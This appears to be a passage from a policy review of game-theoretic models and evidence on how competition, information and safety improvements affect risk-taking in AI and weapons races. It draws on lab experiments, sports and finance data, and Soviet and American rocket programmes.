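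States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Trager and his co-authors compare this with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. In that race, a strong state stays careful even if its rival is equally strong, because it thinks it will probably win. A weak state cuts safety because it assumes it is behind.

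Their main finding is that openness usually makes the race safer, but can make it more dangerous when the race is highly decisive. In their charted example, which has an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes harmful above a decisiveness of about 6. Above that level, two strong states that learn they are close together cut more safety than they would if they didn't know the gap. As decisiveness falls, close rivals that know the gap restore their precautions quickly, because carelessness no longer gains them much. States that have to guess the gap restore theirs more slowly.

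High decisiveness alone does not make openness harmful. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams, the effect of openness also depends on enmity and the range of capabilities. If enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 3, the chance of disaster is 27 percent when capabilities are public and 13 percent when each team knows only its own. If enmity is 0.3 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance is 27 percent when capabilities are public and 49 percent when they are private. Secrecy helps in the first case because a careless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, which is rare when capabilities vary so much.

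Trager and his co-authors illustrate the argument with historical races:

- **Far apart, with secrecy.** In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built them in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.
- **Close together, in the open.** When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite project new priority. It had a failed test in December, and the United States put a satellite into orbit in January.
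- **Far apart, in the open.** Most states that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have not tried to race the nuclear powers, whose lead is public knowledge.
- **Close together, with secrecy.** South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.

The missile case is the most troubling of these, because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the Soviet programme. A state that wrongly believes it is far behind may take the same risks as one that really is. The cases are weak evidence about safety, though, because they show governments speeding up or holding back but contain little about whether anyone tested less carefully. The authors also chose them to illustrate the model, so they cannot count as a test of it.

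The atomic bomb comes closer to showing how decisiveness affects caution. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible. American spending on the bomb grew enormously, and the share of effort going to safety fell. But the United States was also at war by then, which could explain both changes just as well.

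### More rivals and more reckless ones

The gap between the top two teams tends to shrink as more teams enter, because the second-best of many is likely to be closer to the best. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public and range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.6, the chance of disaster is 48 percent with two teams and 72 percent with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives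 sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, Dziuda explains in an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. Below the critical number of firms, they also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, but above that number they make it more dangerous.

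Gan also finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder, provided that the industry's total danger at a given level of research does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds a fixed danger of its own, the others may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Gan tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from rivalry. In an illustrative scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Rivalry for the prize explains about 65 percent of that difference in risk, and the rest arises because each laboratory bears only part of the danger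 it creates. This split depends partly on the method, because Gan assumes how fast the laboratories race and then sets the rivalry strong enough to produce that speed.

The number of rivals may matter less than how reckless they are. Polborn (2025) finds that all players choose the same level of recklessness even if they value the prize differently, and that only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding a third or fourth makes everyone more careful. Polborn later found the opposite with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda.

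Trager and his co-authors also find that one side's recklessness makes the other side less careful. They suggest that democracies fear disaster more than autocracies do, and show that a democracy would choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. So even a careful leader can become dangerous if its rival is reckless.

It is less clear whether one competitor's caution spreads in the same way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if a firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals will slow down in response. In Gan's calculations, rivals slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all laboratories.

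### Why the models disagree about close races

Armstrong and colleagues consider a close race the most dangerous kind, while Stafford and colleagues argue that a desperate laggard becomes safer when it catches up. They disagree partly about who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, a laggard that is far behind and certain to lose adds no danger, however careless it is.

Trager and his co-authors test this assumption by letting the loser's safety count too. Both sides then choose less safety in most of the cases they examine, because part of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. A wider gap still lowers the risk, but by much less. When only the winner's safety counts, with an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10, their equations give a 78 percent chance of disaster at a tie and 53 percent at a gap of 0.5. When both sides' safety counts equally, the figures are 88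 and 80 percent.

The more important difference between the models is what a state gains by catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability improves a team's score but doesn't make its AI safer, and two tied teams abandon all precautions however capable they are. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that knows more can get the same performance with less danger.

The models also differ in whether a side can wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and the race then ends, so a team that has just caught up cannot wait and learn more. States in Stafford and colleagues' model can, and an even chance of mastering the technology first may be worth the wait. But these states choose between only a few versions of a weapon, so they cannot gain a slight advantage by skipping one more week of tests. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model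 gradually loses its safety through small cuts of that kind.

The drone-swarm race has features of both. Each side can start a war with a faulty swarm, and engineers who have caught up should better understand why swarms fail, as Stafford and colleagues assume. But commanders can shorten testing a week at a time, and they are most tempted to do so when the other side is about to finish. Catching up makes this race safer only if what the laggard's engineers learn reduces the danger more than shorter tests on both sides increase it.

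## Evidence that falling behind increases risk-taking

In the race models, what a laggard should do depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Evidence on what trailing competitors actually do comes mostly from settings where a failed gamble hurts only the person or firm that took it. One experiment uses a game about technology companies, and most of the other data come from sport, finance and laboratory tournaments. The Soviet rocket programmes of the 1960s are closer to a military race, but are single cases and harder to interpret.

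### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company racing a competitor. In every round, both players chose between a Safe and an Unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move took the company forward 1 step, and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps.

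Unsafe moves also paid more right away. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30 percent chance.

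Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand by a choice among six coin-flip bets, to predict Unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time.

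The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups differed in other ways too. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Choosing Unsafe was also hardly reckless at such a low risk, since two players who always did so could expect about 61 units each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe.

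The claim in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. They used a regression on 2,888 choices by 338 people to estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move changed with the state of the race.

The rival's last move was the stronger predictor. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. The coefficient was 0.607, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. If there were no real effect, a result this strong would occur in about 1 in 500 studies (p = 0.002).

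The effect of position was smaller and less certain. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds that they would choose Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). That would turn a 50 percent chance into about 43 percent. Without the player's first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

The sign of a lead's effect also depended on the player's own last move. The interaction between a lead and having just played Unsafe was positive (0.466, p = 0.011). The table adds up the coefficients for each combination of last moves.

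| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in odds of Unsafe per step of lead | Same, without first-round choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% | −21% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% | −4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% | +23% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% | +28% |

In the bottom two rows, the player in front was more likely to choose Unsafe. These rows matter a good deal because players chose Unsafe more often than Safe. The coefficient was also positive in the simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, but neither value (0.106 or 0.065) was significant at the usual level. So the paper's title describes only what happened after both players chose Safe, and even that result depends on which other variables the regression includes.

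The data might hide a real effect of falling behind, because someone who likes Unsafe moves will tend to get ahead and then keep choosing them, which makes leaders look reckless. Including the first-round choice in the regression corrects for some of this, and doing so did make the coefficient more negative. But a single early move is a crude measure of a person's habits. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regression does not establish cause and effect, although the word "drives" in their title suggests that it does. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would be a much better test.

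Both findings are weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. The estimates are −0.286 for position after mutual Safe play (p = 0.064) and 0.282 for the rival's last Unsafe move (p = 0.057).

Other laboratory evidence suggests that risk-taking spreads between rivals. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) ran a tournament over several rounds and found that the winner's choice in one round strongly affected how much risk competitors took in the next. People took less risk when the experimenters stopped showing them the winner's choices or when there were fewer contestants. If states behave similarly, seeing the leader skip tests may increase the laggard's risk-taking more than being behind does.

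### Why private risk changes the result

Players in the AI race experiment could not harm each other, so it tested whether people would risk their own earnings to win, which is different from risking a war that would hurt both sides.

The rule that only winners could suffer setbacks matters even more. A player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe without any danger and earn more in each round. Trailing players would therefore have a reason to choose Unsafe somewhat more often even if they had no hope of catching up. In the drone-swarm race, by contrast, a losing state's faulty swarm can still start a war.

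Losing was also nearly as bad as a setback. If one player always chose Unsafe and the other always chose Safe, the winner would earn about 122 units on average before any setback, and the loser about 5. That corresponds to an enmity of about 0.96, so the experiment resembles a race between bitter rivals.

With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player could even do better by losing. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies the first player's previous move. The first player wins by half a step but can expect only about 12 units after allowing for the likely setback, while the second loses and can expect about 17. A trailing player who understood this had no reason to catch up.

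### Weightlifters close to a medal

Weightlifting allows a cleaner measure of risk, because lifters have to announce a weight before they attempt it. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) used records of 3,763 lifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters had three attempts in each of two styles, and their best successful lift in each style counted towards the final score. A heavier weight would improve the score if the lift succeeded, but each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points.

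Rankings changed a lot within a competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same lifter at different positions on the same day. This mostly keeps differences in ability from distorting the results, since better lifters tend to be in front and also choose heavier weights.

Lifters who were behind took more risk than those in the lead, unless they were far behind. The announced weight was highest for lifters in sixth place, who attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first. It then declined for lower-ranked lifters until, somewhere between eleventh and seventeenth place depending on the estimation method, they took no more risk than the leader.

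The gamble was modest. An extra 1.8 kilograms lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 2 percentage points, although that weight is half the usual increase between attempts.

Lifters' risk-taking seems to have depended more on what they could still win than on how many people were ahead of them. The announced weight rose most sharply between first and second place and between third and fourth, where lifters drop out of the medals. Lifters also attempted about 1.2 kilograms more when the competitor ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and about 1.2 kilograms less when the reverse was true. This agrees with the models in which a follower gambles while it has a chance and stops once it is too far behind. However, a lifter with no hope of a medal can't save much by leaving, so low risk-taking at the bottom doesn't necessarily mean that lifters have quit.

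Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders failed more often than their choices alone would explain. A lifter attempting a given weight was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. The result hardly changed when they controlled for tiredness, so they suspect that athletes perform worse under pressure. A leader may therefore have more accidents than expected without choosing to take more risk.

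### Fund managers who are behind at mid-year

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that investors move much of their new money into the mutual funds with the best results in a calendar year. A manager who climbs from near the bottom of the ranking to the middle gains few customers, so one who is behind in June has a reason to make a large bet that could take the fund to the top.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented American funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased the variability of their returns in the second half of the year more than funds that were winning.

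Later work challenged the result because it relied on monthly returns, which give only a handful of data points for each half of the year and so only a rough estimate of a fund's risk. The finance economist Jeffrey Busse repeated the test with daily returns in 2001 and found no sign that trailing funds raised their risk more than leading ones. He attributed the earlier pattern to correlations between returns on successive days, which distort risk estimates based on monthly returns.

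Even if investors do reward a lucky gamble, managers have other incentives. *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a survey by Ma, Tang and Wang (2024), lists career concerns alongside the wish to attract new money. A manager who expects to lose their job after one more bad quarter may become more careful, as most of the distressed banks that Ben-David and colleagues studied did. But a fund manager gambles mainly with other people's savings, which makes them more like Downs and Rocke's head of state, who gambles to stay in office, than like a state that weighs a disaster against its own defeat.

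*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* reports another negative result, from professional team sport in which teams met in two stages with unequal starting conditions and clear rewards. Theory suggests that the team behind after the first stage should take more risk in the second. The data did not support this, or the prediction that the leading team would sabotage its rival.

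### When the leader gambles too

A leader can sometimes protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble, as the leader does in Cabral's race between two laboratories. Whether this works depends on how closely the results of the two gambles are related.

Suppose a leader is one point ahead with one round left. Each side can stand still or take a gamble that is equally likely to help or hurt, with normally distributed results and a standard deviation of one point. If only the laggard gambles, it wins about 16 percent of the time. If the leader also gambles, independently, the laggard's chance rises to 24 percent, so the leader should stand still.

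The leader gains from copying the laggard's gamble whenever the correlation between their outcomes is above 0.5. When both gamble, the laggard's chance of winning falls to about 6 percent at a correlation of 0.8 and to zero at perfect correlation. Since the laggard wants to avoid being copied, neither side then has a fixed best choice. At a correlation of 0.8, each would gamble about 61 percent of the time.

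A large lead changes the calculation, because a gamble of the same size is unlikely to decide the contest whatever the leader does. In a laboratory tournament of this kind, pairs of people mostly behaved as the theory predicts, and their choices depended on both the size of the lead and the correlation.

Two drone-swarm programmes that rely on the same unproven control method would tend to succeed or fail together. The leader might therefore adopt the method just because the laggard has. This is a sensible way to defend a lead in a tournament, but with weapons it means that both sides deploy unreliable swarms at once.

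### The R-16 and the N1

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in usable long-range missiles in 1960, though the US Air Force had believed the opposite. Its existing intercontinental missile, the R-7, needed enormous launch pads and took hours to prepare. Mikhail Yangel's design bureau developed the replacement, the R-16. The R-16's fuel and oxidiser could stay in the tanks much longer than the R-7's, but they were toxic and ignited on contact with each other.

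Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, pressed for the R-16 missile's first test flight to take place before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. On 23 October, technicians at the Baikonur launch site found faults in a fully fuelled R-16, including a leak. The team worked on the rocket with its tanks full rather than draining them first, which would have been safer but would have meant a long delay.

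The next evening, about half an hour before the planned launch, an electrical error started the second-stage engine. Its flame burned through the stage below, and the rocket exploded. Estimates of the death toll range from 74 to more than 120. Nedelin was among the dead, and many of the victims did not need to be near the rocket. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

This looks like a trailing side dropping a precaution to save time. The shortcut didn't save any, since the first successful R-16 flight came more than three months later, in February 1961. But Nedelin's deadline was a Soviet holiday, not an American launch date, and Yangel was also competing with Sergei Korolev's design bureau, which was developing a rival missile. So some of the pressure would have existed even if the Soviet Union had been ahead.

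Korolev's bureau also designed the N1, a rocket meant to take Soviet cosmonauts to the Moon. The Soviet leadership approved a crewed landing in August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had set the same goal for the United States. The N1's first stage had 30 engines, and the engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground. Building a large enough test stand would have taken time and money that the programme did not have.

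Testing the engines one by one could not make up for this. The engines had valves that worked only once, so none could fly after a test firing. The engineers fired a sample from each batch and used the rest on the rocket, but this missed faults that appeared only when 30 engines ran together.

All four N1 launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed while the first stage was still firing. None carried a crew. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad on 3 July 1969, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. NASA, by contrast, fired the first stages of its Saturn V Moon rocket on the ground before flying them.

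The engineers flew two more rockets without the test after the Americans had won the race to the Moon, which suggests that the race was not their only reason for skipping it. Lack of money probably mattered as well, as did the Soviet habit of finding a rocket's faults by flying it. The engineers later developed engines that they could test before flight, but the government stopped the programme in 1974 before a rocket with the new engines could fly.

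### Apollo 8 and the problem with single cases

The United States took large risks in the same race while it was ahead. Apollo 8 was originally meant to test the Apollo spacecraft in Earth orbit. In August 1968, NASA managers began planning to send it around the Moon instead, because the lunar lander was late and a flight without it would keep the programme moving. American intelligence also expected that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon, and in September a Soviet spacecraft made the trip with tortoises on board.

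Apollo 8 was only the third flight of a Saturn V and the first with people on board. On the previous flight, in April 1968, the rocket had shaken violently, two second-stage engines had shut down early and the third stage had failed to restart. Apollo 8 also carried no lander, so its crew had no second craft to shelter in if theirs lost power, as happened on Apollo 13 in 1970, when the crew sheltered in their lander. The Apollo 8 crew also depended on a single engine to leave lunar orbit.

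NASA still took precautions. Engineers identified what had gone wrong in April and tested their repairs on the ground, and another crew tried out the spacecraft in Earth orbit in October. NASA committed to the Moon flight only after that test. Even so, the leader accepted a danger that it might have put off if its rival had been further behind. This fits the models in which the laggard's threat makes the leader hurry, and it counts against the idea that the trailing side takes all the risks.

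Fatal accidents do not show which side in the Moon race took more risks either, since both had them. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three American astronauts in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Three months later the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on the first crewed flight of the Soyuz, which Soviet officials had launched despite known defects. At the time, both countries still had reason to think they could reach the Moon first.

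Knowing the outcomes also distorts the comparison. In 1963, when the Soviet Union held most of the records in space, NASA decided to fly the Saturn V with all its stages working on the first flight. The usual practice was to add working stages one flight at a time. The first flight succeeded in November 1967, and the decision is now seen as bold and well judged. If the flight had failed as the N1 did, the decision would probably be a standard example of recklessness by the trailing side.

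It is also too easy to decide afterwards who was behind. In October 1960, the Soviet Union trailed in missiles ready for use but led in putting heavy objects into orbit. Someone who wanted to attribute the R-16 explosion to the overconfidence of the leading side could choose the second measure.

Single cases can still show how the mechanism works. In the R-16 case, we know which precaution people dropped, what delay they hoped to avoid, and which commander wanted to avoid it. To learn whether falling behind makes such decisions more common, a historian would need to list the safety checks that both countries skipped or postponed, including those where nothing went wrong, and then check whether each country skipped more of them when its officials believed it was behind.

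## What happens to risk when the laggard's deployments become safer

Suppose the laggard receives help like the software fix in the opening section, which makes its drone swarm less dangerous but no more powerful. If the laggard was going to field the swarm anyway, the direct effect of the help is to make each attempt less dangerous. But a laggard that was holding its swarm back because of the danger may now field it, and one that was using a cautious version may switch to a more powerful one. This risk compensation can cancel or outweigh the direct effect.

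### A laggard that accepts a danger of up to 30 percent

In the earlier one-step test, a laggard with an enmity of 0.6 could not win by waiting, and its swarm ended the race in half of all attempts. It gambled if the chance of disaster in an attempt was below 0.30. The table applies that threshold to three kinds of help. It counts a single attempt by the laggard and assumes the leader causes no disaster.

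| Danger of an attempt without help | Danger with help | What the laggard does | Shared risk without help | Shared risk with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | Gambles either way | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | Gambles only with help | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | Gambles only with help | 0 | 0.02 |

Halving the danger of the laggard's deployments halves the shared risk if the laggard was going to gamble anyway, but creates a new risk if it was waiting, because it now gambles. Cutting the danger to 0.02 also leads a waiting laggard to gamble, but the gamble is then nearly harmless.

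Modest help can therefore be worse than either no help or a lot of it. At a danger of 0.31, the laggard waits and the shared risk is zero. At 0.29, it deploys a swarm that is hardly any safer, and the shared risk jumps to 0.29. Only further safety improvements bring the risk back down. These figures are for a single attempt. Half of all attempts are inconclusive, so a laggard that keeps trying is twice as likely to cause a disaster eventually as the figures show.

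The laggard has good reason to want safety help even when it raises the shared risk. When the danger of its deployment falls from 0.40 to 0.20, its expected payoff rises from −0.6 to −0.5. But the leader, which would have won without the help, now faces a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 30 percent chance of defeat. A laggard's eagerness for safety help is therefore not evidence that the help makes the leader safer.

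Safety help makes deploying more tempting for the laggard if it turns disasters into victories than if it turns them into harmless failures. The example keeps the chance that an attempt ends the race at one half, so every disaster avoided becomes a victory, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10 to 30 percent. That is plausible if the help stops a swarm from mistaking patrols for attacks and the swarm goes on to do its job. If the help is instead a fail-safe that grounds the swarm whenever its sensors disagree, the avoided disasters become harmless failures, and the chance of winning stays at 10 percent. The laggard would then accept a danger of only 0.15, so it would still wait at 0.20.

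A donor will rarely know whether the laggard is waiting. At a danger of 0.40, this laggard would gamble if its enmity were above 0.8, and outsiders can't measure enmity precisely enough to tell whether it is. If the laggard will certainly deploy once it has the help, then help that halves the danger lowers the expected risk only if the laggard was more likely than not to deploy without it. Help that cuts the danger from 0.40 to 0.02 lowers the expected risk if the laggard had more than a 1 in 20 chance of deploying without help.

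This analysis doesn't fully fit test methods, because a test changes the laggard's estimate of the danger before anyone repairs anything. A laggard that puts the danger at 0.20 will gamble, but it will stop if better tests show that the danger is 0.40. Tests could also show an overcautious laggard that its swarm is safer than it feared.

### When both sides' weapons become safer

Stafford and colleagues found the same jump in a full race between two states. In one chart, the leader is at knowledge level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. They varied the danger of a *full deployment*, one at the limit of a state's knowledge, from 5 to 50 percent. The danger of a deployment one step below the limit stayed at 5 percent. The basic version of the technology ended the race in half of attempts, and the advanced version in 95 percent. Each state had a 25 percent chance of moving up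 a level per period.

The overall risk is the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster, in the safest equilibrium available. As the danger of full deployment increases, the overall risk climbs at first, then drops when that danger passes about 17 percent, and drops again past about 20 percent. Stafford and colleagues trace each drop to a change in what the states do:

- **Below about 17 percent,** both states always use the most advanced version they can. Just short of 17 percent, the overall risk is about 18 percent by calculation from the model's rules.
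- **Between about 17 and 20 percent,** the laggard waits and the leader uses the basic version, which it understands better. Both use the advanced version if the laggard catches up. The overall risk is 9 to 10 percent.
- **Above about 20 percent,** neither state deploys while one is behind. If the laggard catches up, both use the basic version. The overall risk is a little under 4 percent.

Safety research moves the states through these ranges in the opposite order. An advance that cut the danger of full deployment from 25 to 15 percent would raise the overall risk from about 4 to 16 percent. Even cutting the danger to 5 percent, the lowest value in the chart, would leave the overall risk at about 5 percent, slightly above where it started.

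Stafford and colleagues' Proposition 1 proves the pattern for states tied at level 2. It assumes that the basic version is moderately effective, and fairly safe for states that know more than they need to build it. The overall risk rises with the danger of full deployment up to some threshold, drops there, and then stays constant because nobody uses the most advanced version any more. For a race with a leader and a laggard, they have numerical calculations over a wide range of settings but no proof.

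When states are tied, it also matters how large the safety advance is, because a large one can reduce overall risk where a smaller one might increase it. With the chart's settings, tied states that avoid the advanced version face an overall risk of about 9 percent, since the basic version is still somewhat dangerous. An advance that brought the danger of full deployment below about 8 percent would lower that overall risk, but one that left the danger between 8 and 20 percent would raise it.

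Bitter rivals benefit more from safety improvements. At an enmity of 0.6, the two drops come only when the danger reaches about 30 and 34 percent, because the states tolerate more danger before they hold back. They use their most advanced weapons even when the danger is 25 percent, so cutting it to 15 percent reduces the overall risk from 27 to 16 percent. At an enmity of 0.3, the same cut quadrupled the overall risk.

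Stafford and colleagues found that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to deploy is moderate. At that level of temptation, states hold back only if they expect their rival to hold back too. Safety help could upset that expectation even if mutual restraint remained possible.

### When the help reaches only the laggard

In Stafford and colleagues' calculations, the danger of full deployment is the same for both states, so any safety improvement also reaches the leader. Their results therefore don't show what happens when only the laggard gets help.

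Their rules can still give an idea of what such help would do. The table uses the chart's settings, except that the danger of full deployment falls from 25 to 12 percent, either for both states or only for the laggard's basic version. In the second case, the danger is again 25 percent for both states if the laggard catches up and uses the advanced version.

| Enmity | Overall risk without help | Help to both sides | Help to the laggard only |
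|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 13% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 13% | 26% |

At an enmity of 0.3, neither side deploys if the laggard gets no safety help. If it does get help, the laggard deploys its swarm, and the leader responds with its own basic swarm rather than risk defeat. Even if the help cut the danger from the laggard's swarm to 1 percent, the overall risk would be nearly 6 percent, mostly from the leader's response. The one-step illustration doesn't include this added risk because it leaves out the leader.

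At an enmity of 0.6, giving safety help only to the laggard has almost no effect. The leader already uses its advanced swarm, acts first and ends the race 95 percent of the time, so the laggard rarely gets a turn.

That result depends on the leader having such a decisive weapon. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.9, both states used swarms that ended the race in only 14 percent of attempts, and the laggard caused most of the danger. Cutting the laggard's danger from 11 to 5 percent would halve the overall risk, from about 41 to 20 percent. Helping a laggard works best when it is already gambling and the leader cannot end the race before the laggard acts.

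### Waiting for a large advance, or improving the weaker weapon

Stafford and colleagues apply their result to autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2022 that major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Such weapons may eventually make fewer mistakes than people do, but before then, a partial advance might convince governments that the weapons are safe enough to use even though they are still dangerous.

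They advise researchers that it would sometimes be better to wait and share safety results only once those results make powerful weapons much less dangerous. They also advise policymakers to consider risk compensation before sharing safety insights about weapons with other governments.

If the laggard is already deploying, waiting to share safety advances makes every attempt in the meantime more dangerous than it has to be. But if the donor shares each small advance as it arrives, the laggard may spend months with a swarm just safe enough that it is tempted to deploy. How much harm this does depends on how quickly the next advance follows.

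The other suggestion is to make a basic, less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous advanced version. Using the chart's settings, suppose the states are tied, enmity is 0.3, and the advanced version carries a 19 percent danger. Both states use the advanced version, and the overall risk is about 20 percent. If researchers cut the danger of the basic version from 5 to 1 percent, without making the advanced version any safer, both states have reason to switch to the basic one, and the overall risk falls below 2 percent.

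In the model, this option exists only for a state at level 2. A laggard at level 1 can build nothing weaker than the basic version, and making that version safer tempts it to deploy. A real laggard may have more options. If its engineers can build a swarm that needs an operator's approval for each strike, a donor could make that swarm safer without doing the same for the fully autonomous one.

### When safety gains turn into performance

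Risk compensation can happen gradually, without a sudden decision to deploy. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which a breakthrough makes many AI systems safe with little loss of performance. Every company and government learns how to use it, but several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains that the developers have traded the extra safety for performance. Cyclists with helmets may also take more risks, but this usually cancels only part of the helmet's benefit. The pressure on developers to outdo their rivals can cancel all the benefit of the extra safety. If every developer becomes more powerful by the same amount, they have all given up safety without gaining an advantage over each other.

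Developers stop trading safety for performance when they reach a *performance boundary*, the level beyond which more performance is too expensive to be practical. Any further safety gain then reduces risk, because they cannot trade it for more performance. Small safety advances may therefore have no effect on total safety, while large ones do.

In the opening section's example of the formula by Jensen and colleagues, doubling the productivity of safety work turned odds of 9 to 1 against disaster into 18 to 1. A reckless developer that had already reached the boundary would keep the whole gain. Suppose instead that a developer can still improve its performance, and that safety falls in proportion to any rise in performance (θ = 1). If it doubles its performance, its odds return to 9 to 1, a 10 percent chance of disaster. If it can raise performance by only half, its odds are 12 to 1, a chance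 of about 8 percent.

Safety advances may therefore do the most good where developers care least about safety. Careful developers operate well short of the boundary, so they have the most room to trade safety for performance. Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about bitter rivals, who already use their most powerful weapons.

The two models differ on whether a safety advance can increase risk overall. Modeling Cooperation says this would require the advance to work at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule to decide who wins. It calls these assumptions restrictive and considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. It also warns that safety work may lead researchers to technologies that move the performance boundary outwards, which would allow some further risk compensation.

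Much of the disagreement comes from how the models represent developers' choices. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, developers adjust performance gradually, so a small advance leads to a small adjustment. Stafford and colleagues give each state two or three options, and a small advance can tip a state from not deploying to deploying something dangerous. The drone-swarm race involves both kinds of choice. Engineers can raise a swarm's speed a little at a time, but a government either lets the swarm choose its own targets or does not. A net increase in risk is more plausible for the decision about targets.

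### Danger as a reason for restraint

Danger can also slow a race when it affects both rivals at once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Knowledge of safety advances at a fixed rate, *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a *hazard*, a rate at which disaster may strike and end all profits. If the firms are level and keep pace with safety knowledge, there is no hazard.

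In the simplest version, the hazard is the same however far the leader gets ahead of safety. Two cutoffs then determine what the firms do. They depend on *g*, on how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), and on how strongly its rival's progress lowers them (β):

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
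- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In one of their illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm would slow down even if its rival always raced. If an invention cut the hazard to 0.4, two firms that had been keeping pace with safety would stop doing so, since either could do better by racing. They would then face a hazard for as long as they raced, and disaster would eventually be certain, though it would take longer to arrive than if they had raced at the old hazard.

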